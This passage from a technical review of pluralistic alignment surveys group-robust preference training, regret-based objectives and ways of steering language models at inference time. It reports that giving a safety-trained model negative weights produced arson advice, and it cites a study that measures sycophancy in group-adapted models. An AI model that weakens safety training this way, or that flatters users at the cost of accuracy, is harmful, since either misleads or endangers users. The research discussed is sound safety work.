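The published experiments mostly favour robust training, but they are small, and the gains depend heavily on what makes a group worse off. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with two simulated groups and a simple linear policy, training on 300 comparisons and repeating each run with 20 random seeds. They compared robust training with ordinary training and with importance sampling, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. In the first scenario, one group supplied 20% of the data and the other 80%. In the second, the groups were equal in size, but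 one group compared options that were closer together, which makes preferences harder to learn. The third scenario combined the two.

The robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss in all three scenarios. When the groups differed only in size, importance sampling did almost as well, and in one variation of the setup it exactly matched the robust version of IPO. When the groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, importance sampling was identical to ordinary training and so could not help. Adaptive weights are most useful in this case, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found on MultiNLI.

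In some variations, the robust version of IPO overfitted. It had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO, but the options it ranked highest were worse for the worst-off group. The robust version of DPO did not have this problem.

Ramesh and colleagues tested robust training on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who gave each answer. They used data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question and country, they treated the most popular answer as the preferred reply and a random other answer as the rejected one. They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, with ordinary IPO and with the robust version, using five random seeds.

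The robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries, though the paper shows these differences only in plots. The algorithm raised the weights of two countries that were already behind before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had more data than any other country, so weighting by inverse size would have moved weight away from it. Adaptive weights may therefore work better here, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test this, since they left importance sampling out of the experiment.

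There are other reasons for caution. The model chose a letter from a list, which is a very different task from writing a reply to a grieving user. Each country's test set was a tenth of its data, or about 31 questions for China. Only the most popular answer in each country counted, so a 51 to 49 split was treated the same as near unanimity, and the training did nothing for the minority in the worst-off country.

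Ramesh and colleagues say that their method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. This follows from the algorithm, because when the groups' losses rise and fall together, their weights barely change, and robust training becomes ordinary training with equal weights. A developer can easily check for this by training an ordinary model and comparing the groups' losses.

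Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether a single policy can serve two groups. In the GPT-2 experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Pooled training had neglected the minority's preference, but MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was the easy case, because the two preferences were compatible.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with contrasting tastes. The first pair was the elementary-school and PhD groups from the reward-model test, and GPT-4 again simulated the annotators. Each training set included 30 simulated users from each group, and by the fourth round the clustering had assigned every user to the correct group. Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the original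 Tulu2-7B, once from each group's point of view. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Ratios compare the number of users in the first group to the number in the second.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
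| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF compares very well with a single reward trained at 10:1. In the first pair, it raises the minority's win rate from 45.1% to 60.0% and the majority's slightly. With the single reward, the minority's win rate is below 50% in all three pairs, so by GPT-4's judgement pooled training left these users worse off than no training.

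But the description of the set-up suggests that MaxMin-RLHF was trained on evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward trained at 1:1. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the worse-off group then shrinks to between one and six points. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about seven points. The gains are all in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but none of them would be convincing alone.

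It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the max-min rule. Unlike the baseline, MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward for each group and trains on the lowest one. If the max-min rule were responsible for the gain, one would expect one group to improve at some cost to the other, but both groups did better than under the 1:1 baseline in all three pairs. Two separate reward models may simply provide a better training signal than one that mixes both groups' preferences. Training a policy on the average of the two learned rewards would have separated these explanations, but Chakraborty and colleagues do not report doing so. GPT-4 also both supplied the preferences and scored the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people with those tastes would have agreed with the scores.

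### When reweighting groups is not enough

Group DRO assumes that the mix of groups may change, but that the people in each group will keep asking the same kinds of questions and giving the same kinds of answers. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) drops this second assumption and also protects against changes in each group's prompts and preferences. This makes three levels of robustness, each with its own setting for how much change to allow.

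At the group level, the weights can move only a limited distance from the groups' shares of the training data. If the shares are 80% and 20% and the limit is 0.1, the smaller group's weight can rise to at most 0.3. Like Ramesh and colleagues' $\chi$, this limit stops one group from taking all the weight.

For prompts, the algorithm searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation that makes the loss as large as possible, and trains on the altered version. For preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded choices could have been reversed. When the model's margin in favour of the chosen reply is positive, the worst-case loss is the usual DPO loss plus $\rho$ times that margin. The usual DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but with the extra term the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.9 when $\rho$ is 0.05, so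 training does not push the margin above that value.

Jian and Yang tested the levels separately and together on a dataset of short texts about emotions. With the other two levels switched off, their method reduces to that of Ramesh and colleagues, so the experiment doubles as an independent test of group reweighting. These are the worst-group accuracies (%) for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, first with the training mix of groups and then with a changed mix:

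| Training | Same mix | Changed mix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Group level only | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Preference level only | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Prompt level only | 83.8 | 80.4 |
| All three levels | 85.1 | 81.7 |

Group reweighting on its own made almost no difference, even for the kind of change it is meant to handle. In a second model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst-group accuracy under the changed mix was 83.4% with or without it. Most of the improvement came from protection against altered prompts. This seems consistent with what Sagawa and colleagues found. If the model generalises poorly to new examples from the worst group, giving more weight to that group's training examples will not solve the problem. Training on perturbed prompts may help because it acts as a form of regularisation.

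The six groups in this test were clusters an algorithm found in the text, so they may not have differed much in their preferences. Reweighting might help more when the groups consist of real people and hold opposed views. Still, anyone who uses group robust preference optimisation should compare it with well-regularised ordinary DPO, which Ramesh and colleagues did not do in their experiments.

Group DRO can also make a model worse at its task. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were categories of label, such as shared decision-making, and some were much rarer than others. On the three smaller of four Llama models, standard group DRO lowered the main labelling F1 score by an average of 1.9 points and the F1 score for finer labels by 1.6. F1 combines the share of correct labels the model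 finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

Fodeh and colleagues blame the way the group weights behave. A small batch may contain few or no examples from a group, so the estimate of that group's loss is noisy and its weight fluctuates. The exponential update also never brings a weight to exactly zero, so groups that are already doing well always keep some of the emphasis. When the algorithm turns the weights into multipliers on the loss, nothing limits how large a multiplier can become. And because the weights must sum to one, raising the weight of a hard group reduces the weight left for easy groups, whose examples are still useful for training.

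Their replacement tracks a running average of each group's loss and uses a different update rule that can set a group's weight to zero. It then converts the weights into multipliers that range from 1 to a ceiling, which they set between 10 and 30. Only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1. The algorithm divides the total loss by the sum of the multipliers, so easier groups still lose some relative influence, but the ceiling limits how many times more one group can count than another.

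With these changes, the average score was 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than with standard group DRO. The groups' average loss on validation data was 21% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 15% lower than with standard group DRO. These figures imply that standard group DRO reduced the groups' losses by roughly 8% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even though it lowered the smaller models' task scores.

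## What does a robustly trained model commit to before deployment?

Once a robustly trained model is deployed, nobody can change the group weights used to train it. Training also fixes which groups count, which prompts represent each group, whether the algorithm compares groups by loss, reward or regret, the scale it uses to compare them, and how varied the model's responses remain. How much a group gives up depends most on whether the prompt identifies the user's group.

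### Training with and without group labels

Ramesh and colleagues showed that robust and ordinary training have the same optimum when the prompt includes the group label. For any policy, a group's KL-penalised reward equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between that policy and the group's own best policy. Because the label makes each group's prompts distinct, a flexible enough model can match every group's best policy on that group's prompts, which reduces all the divergences to zero. No group has to lose reward for another to gain it, and the max-min rule only determines which groups bear the remaining errors.

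The single policy that Chakraborty and colleagues train has no label for the user's group, so it must compromise between groups that want different replies to the same prompt, however much data or capacity it has. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a minimal example of the loss. Two equally common types of user each value their own preferred response at 1 and the other type's at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 0.5, while a policy given the user's type can achieve 1.

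Brodkey and colleagues also tested a label-aware method on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. They measured distortion, the value a group would get from its best fixed mix of options divided by the value it actually got. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the label-aware method and 1.28 with a method that ignored groups, so the best fixed mix would have given that group 8% more value than the first method and 28% more than the second. Choosing between four coffees is much easier than writing a reply, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

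The system needs the group label at deployment as well as in training, and the developer has to name the groups in advance. Brodkey and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a person can count as both Japanese and religious, whereas group robust preference optimisation gives each comparison a single label. If a user supplies no label, or one that training never included, neither objective constrains what the model does.

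### What a compromise leaves for later steering

An unlabelled policy that settles on a compromise can also leave later methods with little to work with. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, illustrate this with responses that are numbers $y$ between 0 and 1 and two users whose rewards conflict:

$$r_1(y) = 1 - y^2, \qquad r_2(y) = 1 - (1-y)^2$$

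User 1 wants $y=0$ and user 2 wants $y=1$. The average of their rewards is $0.75 - (y-0.5)^2$, so without a KL penalty, a policy trained on the average always answers 0.5, and each user gets 0.75. The max-min policy is the same, because the lower of the two expected rewards can't exceed their average, and the average reaches 0.75 only if the policy always answers 0.5.

Now suppose the system uses best-of-N at deployment, drawing several responses and returning the one that scores highest for the user who is asking. If every response is 0.5, choosing among them makes no difference. The table gives each user's expected reward under that policy and under two policies whose responses vary more.

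| Responses drawn | Always 0.5 | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 or 1, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.933 | 0.938 |

Of the three policies, the compromise is the best for users who get a single response and the worst for users who get the best of four. Takakura and colleagues prove that the uniform policy is optimal for the two users' average reward when each gets the better of two responses. So the right policy to train depends on what happens after training, and max-min training does not take that into account.

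A KL penalty lessens the problem. If the reference policy is uniform and $\beta$ is 0.01, both training rules produce a bell-shaped distribution of responses centered at 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A single response is then worth 0.745 on average and the best of four about 0.81, still well below 0.933.

Takakura and colleagues found a similar collapse in Mistral 7B, an open language model. They used two rewards, one favouring a response length of 50 and the other 150. Training on the average of the two produced only medium-length answers, while training that accounted for later best-of-N selection produced both short and long ones. Each reward fell with the square of the distance from its target length, so the set-up favoured a compromise from the start, as in the toy example.

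The argument fails when no good compromise exists. In the grieving user's case, with only a secular and a spiritual reply, the max-min policy gives each reply half the time. Because both replies stay available, best-of-4 sampling raises each user's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.94. Training on the average reward would make later steering much worse here. If 80% of users are secular and there is no KL penalty, the policy always gives the secular reply, so drawing more samples can't help the religious users.

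Suppose there is also a reply that mentions both faith and friends. If it is worth 0.6 to each group, it is better than a coin flip between the other two replies, so the max-min policy always gives it and best-of-N cannot score above 0.6 for either group. If it is worth 0.4, the coin flip is better, so the policy gives each of the other two replies half the time. Robust training can therefore either eliminate or preserve variety. A developer can find out which by sampling many replies to the same prompt and checking how often each group's preferred kind appears.

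### Reward or regret?

The rule also needs something to compare across groups. Ramesh and colleagues compare losses, and Chakraborty and colleagues compare rewards less the KL penalty. Another possibility is regret, the amount by which a group's reward falls short of the best it could have had. The choice can change the outcome, as it does with these four responses:

| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Lowest reward | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Highest regret |
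|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.20** |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Max-min reward picks A and min-max regret picks B. Moving from A to B lowers group 1's reward by 0.15 and raises group 2's by 0.45, but max-min reward doesn't count that gain because group 2 isn't the worst off. Regret compares each group's reward with the best it could get, and no available response gives group 1 more than 0.5. This comparison also prevents a divided group from keeping all the weight after its loss can fall no further. I would not call either rule fairer in general, because a group that no response serves well arguably has a stronger claim on the model's developer, and regret doesn't account for that claim.

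Regret has a clear technical advantage because the arbitrary constant in each group's Bradley-Terry scores cancels. If all of group 1's scores rose by 1, max-min reward would pick D, the worst response for group 1, while regret would still pick B. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about preference learning more generally, arguing that reward-based methods need an extra assumption, such as normalisation, to anchor the scores.

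Such offsets occur in practice. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) examined a Bradley-Terry reward model on a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies. Scores were much higher on average for the helpfulness data than for the harmlessness data, and training on them made the model more helpful but neglected harmlessness. A max-min rule applied to the same scores without correcting them would probably put too much weight on harmlessness, because it would look worst off.

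Regret solves only part of the problem of scale. If group 1's scores triple, perhaps only because its members choose more consistently, max-min reward switches from A to B and min-max regret switches from B to A.

Regret also depends on which other responses are available. If a fifth response were worth 1 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, neither rule would pick it, but it would raise the highest value available to group 1, and min-max regret would switch from B to A. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises a related concern, that a bound on regret for one set of feasible policies does not generally hold for another. A developer who replaces the reference model, or adds a safety rule that excludes some replies, would have to recalculate the regrets.

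### Minimising regret when nobody knows the types

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use regret to train a single policy for users whose types are unknown. They first have to find the types. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the reference policy, one for each type, and alternates between two steps:

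1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of belonging to each type. This depends on how common the type is and how well its copy predicts the annotator's choices.
2. Train each copy with DPO, counting each annotator's comparisons in proportion to those probabilities, and update the estimate of how common each type is.

Suppose two types are equally common and an annotator has made two choices. The copy for the first type gave each choice a probability of 0.8, and the copy for the second gave each 0.4. The joint probabilities are 0.64 and 0.16, so the annotator counts 80% towards the first type and 20% towards the second. The clustering in MaxMin-RLHF would assign this person entirely to the first type, based on only two choices.

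EM-DPO produces a separate policy $\pi_k^*$ for each type $k$. A system that knew a user's type could simply deploy the matching one. When it doesn't, Chidambaram and colleagues combine them into a policy $\pi$ that keeps the highest regret as low as possible, with a KL penalty. The regret of type $k$ is

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\!\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_k^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_k^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

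The expression inside the brackets is DPO's implicit reward, without the term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels here too.

Minimising this directly requires fresh responses from $\pi$ and scores from every type's policy at each step. The version they tested needs less computation. It trains one policy with DPO for a few batches, measures the regrets, gives more weight to annotators who probably belong to the types with high regret, and repeats. Another variant needs no further training. It chooses mixing proportions through a small zero-sum game, then answers each prompt with a type's policy drawn at random in those proportions. This mixture keeps each type's preferred responses available for later selection, much as in the last column of the table for Takakura and colleagues' example.

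Chidambaram and colleagues tested the less computationally demanding version on Mistral 7B with simulated users. On survey questions from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, its highest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the type policies. On a dataset of artificial personalities, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. This second result is a 45% reduction relative to the equal mixture, which the paper describes as almost halving the regret, but a 17% reduction relative to ordinary DPO.

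My main reservation is that the team calculated these regrets for the types the algorithm inferred, using those types' own policies to score them. The team used four types on both datasets, although they had built the second from three personalities. At least one of the four must therefore split or blend the real personalities, and a worst-case rule protects that type as it would a real group.

The types may also be impossible to recover. Suppose half the population has one set of preferences, the other half has the exact opposite, and each person makes one choice between two responses. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that letting each person choose among three responses solves this under mild conditions, at least when rewards are linear in known features. In the personality data, two of the three personalities were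 exact opposites. Switching from two options to three raised accuracy for those two from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, and lowered it for the third from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the true types and plenty of data reached between 71% and 77%, so the inferred types were still rough.

### The case for committing

Even when the groups are correct, robust training commits the model to the mix of prompts each group had in training, because group-robust methods usually assume, as *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) does, that only the groups' shares will change. Suppose one group has a loss of 1.2 on prompts about religion and 0.4 on everything else. If a tenth of its training prompts are about religion, its average loss is 0.48, so a group with a steady loss of 0.6 gets the extra weight instead. If half of its prompts after release are about religion, its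 average loss is 0.8, which is higher than the other group's, so it needed the extra weight more.

A developer can look for such failures before release, which is the best argument for committing to one policy. Testing is harder when the model's behaviour depends on who is asking. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four models to each of 13 US demographic groups by three methods, making 156 versions. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or frankness, on prompts that gave no sign of the user's group. The side effects differed between groups and often moved in opposite directions on different measures, so averaging the measures hid much of the change. With DPO, every group got models that better matched its opinions, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on all five demographic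 dimensions, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status.

An operator who offered 13 such versions would need to test each one. If users can set the weights to any value, the operator can test only a sample of settings and hope the rest behave similarly. With an unlabelled robust policy, the operator has only one version to test. Adding group labels removes much of this advantage, because each label can bring out different behaviour from the same parameters.

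A policy that needs no group label also spares users from disclosing their group. A religious user in a country that persecutes their faith may prefer getting a mediocre reply to having a system record why they wanted a different one. This protects users only at deployment, since MaxMin-RLHF still needs to know which training comparisons came from the same person.

However, personalising a system doesn't always require users to declare a group. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use feedback with no annotator identities to learn the main ways in which preferences vary, then adapt to a new user by asking for some of that user's preferences. Those answers can themselves reveal things about the user. The experiments also involve embodied control tasks, not language models. Takakura and colleagues point to a simpler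 option, which is to let users choose from several responses. The provider then needn't know anyone's preferences in advance, but this helps only if the policy still produces responses that differ in ways users care about.

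## How can the weights be changed after training?

Inference-time steering relies on a consequence of the closed-form solution for KL-penalised training. Suppose a developer has trained one model for each criterion, all from the same reference policy and with the same $\beta$. Each model's policy $\pi_i$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, and the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is

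$$\pi^*_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta} \;=\; \prod_i \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r_i/\beta}\right)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

The middle step works because the weights sum to one, so the powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiply to give $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last step drops each model's normalising constant, which depends only on the prompt. In principle, the best policy for any weighting can therefore be constructed from a few trained models without knowing the rewards. The algebra also applies to user groups, with one model per group, but researchers have developed most of these methods for criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

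A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the reply to the grieving user has reached "What may help is your" and only two tokens can follow, "friends" and "faith". A model trained for secular users gives "friends" 90%, and a model trained for religious users gives it 20%. With equal weights, the product is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.42$ for "friends" and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.28$ for "faith". After rescaling, "friends" has a 60% probability. If the religious model's weight rises to 0.7, that probability falls to 42%.

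Averaging the two models' probabilities would give 55% and 41%, so the two rules barely differ here. They differ much more when a compromise exists. Suppose each model gives its own group's reply 69%, the other group's reply 1%, and a reply that mentions both friends and faith 30%. Averaging leaves the reply that mentions both at 30%, but the product raises it to 64%, because each of the other two replies has a very low probability under one of the models. Averaging suits distributional pluralism, while the product favours replies that have no very low probability under any heavily weighted model.

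The KL penalty is essential to combining single-criterion models. Shi and colleagues prove that if the penalty lets a model rule out a response completely, no way of combining the models can always find the best compromise. Their simplest example has no penalty and four possible replies. Two of them score 1 and −1 on the first criterion, and −1 and 1 on the second. A third scores 0.5 on both criteria, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Each model always gives the reply that scores highest on its own criterion, so the models contain no information about which of the other two replies is the good compromise. A very small $\beta$ has nearly the same effect. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the reference policy gives the replies equal probability, each model gives the compromise about once for every 22,000 times it gives its highest-scoring reply. Small training errors could easily obscure a probability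 that low.

### Mixing the predictions of several models

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, applies the product identity one token at a time. At each step, the system runs every single-criterion model on the prompt and the reply so far. For each possible next token, it computes the weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities, then adds the token with the highest sum to the reply.

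The system always picks the token with the highest total, so the weights do not set proportions. In the two-token example, it always writes "friends" when the religious model's weight is below 0.61 and "faith" when it is above. A long reply contains many such choices, which flip at different weights, so the reply can still change gradually. A developer could instead sample tokens from the mixed distribution, which would restore the 60% and 42% given above.

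Combining the models token by token only approximates the exact policy, because the product identity holds for complete responses. For example, say two models give each of two openings a 50% chance. After the first opening, their probabilities for the rest of the reply are identical. After the second, one model gives a secular ending a 99% chance and a spiritual ending 1%, and the other has these reversed. With equal weights, the exact policy uses the first opening 83% of the time, because either ending to the second opening has only a 1% chance under one of the models. Mixing next-token probabilities gives each opening 50%, since the models' probabilities differ only after the opening. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token-level decoding may degrade performance.

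The paper justifies looking for the highest-scoring response by proving that the complete response with the highest product is the most likely one under the reference policy among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. However, the user cannot choose the threshold, and a greedy search can miss that response if its first few tokens have low scores.

The single-criterion models also have to be close to optimal. If each model's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of its optimal value, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $C$, the exact product loses at most $2e^{C}L$ in the KL-penalised objective, in units of $\beta$. With $L$ at 0.1, the bound is about 0.5 when $C$ is 1 and about 30 when $C$ is 5, so it is only informative for models that have stayed near the reference policy. The bound also doesn't cover the error from choosing tokens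 one at a time.

The models need a common tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens), but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To save compute with very large models, they also describe a variant in which the developer trains only small models, one per criterion. At each token, the system divides each small model's probability after training by its probability before training, and raises this ratio to the criterion's weight. It then multiplies the large model's probability by the results.

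The weights can be negative as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for safety and gave the safety model negative weights. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 with the helpful model alone to −14.9 with weights of 5 for the helpful model and −4 for the safety model, and the replies included enthusiastic advice on arson. A model trained to be safe can therefore be used to make another model more dangerous. Anyone who lets users set the weights should allow only non-negative values that sum to one.

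### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

*Rewarded soups* (2023) also fine-tunes one model per criterion, but combines the models' parameters. If model $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$, the system computes $\sum_i w_i \theta_i$ once for a given set of weights and then runs the result as a single model. This avoids running several models for each token, but all the models must have the same architecture and start fine-tuning from the same parameters.

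The method assumes that the best policy for any weighting is among the averaged models. Shi and colleagues prove that the KL penalty does not guarantee this. Their counterexample has three responses, three criteria and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 1/3. Criterion $i$ gives response $i$ a reward of 1 and the others 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A two-layer network scores each response by multiplying two parameters, one from each layer. In the model for criterion $i$, both parameters for response $i$ are 1 and the rest are 0.

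Averaging the three models in proportions $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ sets both parameters for response $i$ to $\lambda_i$, so its score becomes $\lambda_i^2$. If a user wants weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs scores with the same differences between them, which means $t$, $t + 1/3$ and $t + 2/3$ for some $t \ge 0$. The proportions would have to be the square roots of these scores and sum to one. But the smallest possible sum of the square roots is 1.39, at $t = 0$, so no average of the three models gives the best policy.

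The theorem shows only that such cases exist. In this one, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 23%, 32% and 45%. Averaging with the user's own weights comes close, giving 27%, 30% and 42%.

Shi and colleagues observe that if models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is identical to mixing their log-probabilities, so rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding give the same result. They also point out that very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In attention layers, for example, reversing the sign of two particular matrices leaves the output unchanged, because the model only uses their product. When they did this to the last two layers of one model, averaging it with another worked noticeably worse, while mixing predictions was unaffected. Averaging therefore seems safest when fine-tuning has moved the models only a little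 from their common starting point.

### Predicting the final reward from a partial response

Value-guided decoding leaves the language model alone and trains a separate model to predict where a partial response is heading. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value $V(x, y_{\le t})$ of a partial response as the average reward it would receive if the reference policy wrote the rest. With one value function per criterion, the system chooses the next token $z$ with probability

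$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\; \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, V_i(x, y_{\le t}, z)\Big)$$

This has the same form as the closed-form solution, with a value in place of a reward. To train a value function, the developer can sample complete responses from the reference policy, score them with a reward model, and fit the value function to predict the final score from each partial response. The developer can also train each prediction to match the one after it, because the value of a partial response equals the average value after one more token.

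The value function also makes errors. Mudgal and colleagues tested their value functions on pairs of complete replies from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The value functions' preferred reply matched the human choice 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model of the same size.

A more basic problem is that the steered policy, not the reference policy, will write the rest of the response, and it is better at finding high rewards. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose tokens A and B. After A, the final reward is always 0.5. After B, the reference policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the values of A and B are 0.5 and 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula above gives B a probability of only 12%. The exact KL-penalised policy chooses B 98% of the time, because it can steer towards the good ending after B.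 Mudgal and colleagues prove that their formula is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, and note that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for complete responses.

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, address this by training each value function in rounds. The first round uses responses from the reference policy, and each later round uses responses from the model steered by the latest value function. In the example, the steered policy almost always finds the good ending after B, so the value of B rises from 0.3 to 0.88 with the KL penalty included. Using 0.88 in the formula gives exactly the right probability for B. The team proves that, for a single criterion and exact values, no round makes the policy worse, although the proof concerns an idealised setting with unlimited time steps.

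Carleton and colleagues trained a small language model as the value function for each criterion and used it to guide models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, helpfulness took four rounds, harmlessness three and humour two. To collect the data, they paused responses at random points, had the model finish each one in several ways, and used the average score of the endings as the partial response's value. At each step, the value functions score only the few tokens that are most likely under the reference policy. This saves computation, but steering can never introduce a token outside that shortlist.

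Training in rounds doesn't remove every approximation. Values under the reference policy combine exactly, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but the improved values don't. Each improved value describes how well a response could turn out if the rest of it served that criterion alone, so their weighted sum overestimates what a compromise can achieve. With perfect value functions and no shortlist, MAVIS would give the same next-token probabilities as multi-objective decoding with perfect models, so it would also give 50% to the opening that leads to a conflict.

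Value functions can also guide longer steps. Blockwise controlled decoding chooses among continuations of, say, 32 tokens, as the adversarial method of Son and colleagues does. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the replies became longer. Adding a negative weight on length restored their original length without retraining, but reduced their quality somewhat. The value functions also worked on larger versions of the same base model, although the team had trained them on the responses of a smaller one.

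### Reward models that score every token

An ordinary reward model scores only complete responses, so it offers little guidance halfway through a sentence. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid the need for a value function by making the reward model itself a language model. It defines the reward of a response as the sum of the log-probabilities that it gives to the tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

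The developer trains one such model per criterion on ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss to give preferred responses higher total scores. This training doesn't require sampling from the language model. At each generation step, the system multiplies the unchanged base model's probability for a token by each reward model's probability for that token raised to the power $w_i/\beta$.

Xu and colleagues prove that requiring a reward to be a log-probability loses no generality, even though log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities have to sum to one. Any reward can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt. For example, if the only two possible responses have rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting about 1.31 gives −0.31 and −1.31, the logarithms of 73% and 27%. The two versions of the reward are equivalent because the responses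 are still one point apart, and only differences matter to the comparisons and to the optimal policy.

However, the proof covers complete responses, while the system rescales the probabilities at every token as it writes, so the approximation in multi-objective decoding applies here too. A token-level reward model is also independent of the base model it will guide, so its scores cannot reflect how that model is likely to continue. The same independence let Xu and colleagues use reward models with 7 billion parameters to steer a 65-billion-parameter base model that they lacked the resources to train.

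Their experiment also shows that a weight is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. To trace the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, they set the helpfulness coefficient plus one fifth of the harmlessness coefficient equal to one, so the harmlessness coefficient could be as high as 5 but the helpfulness coefficient could be at most 1. A setting labelled "equal weights" in one system may strongly favour one criterion in another.

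Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, object that separately trained reward models may conflict when a system combines them, and that running one for each criterion is slow. They train a single reward model that takes the weights as an input. Their starting point is low-rank adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning a model cheaply. It leaves each large parameter matrix $\theta_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$. PARM inserts a small square matrix between them:

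$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,M(w)\,A$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. One part of $M$ is the same for all users, and a linear layer computes the rest from the weights $w$, so a few numbers can adjust a model with billions of parameters. Because that layer is linear, PARM blends parameters much as rewarded soups does. But PARM trains them jointly for use in a blend, whereas rewarded soups trains each model separately, with no guarantee that the blend will work.

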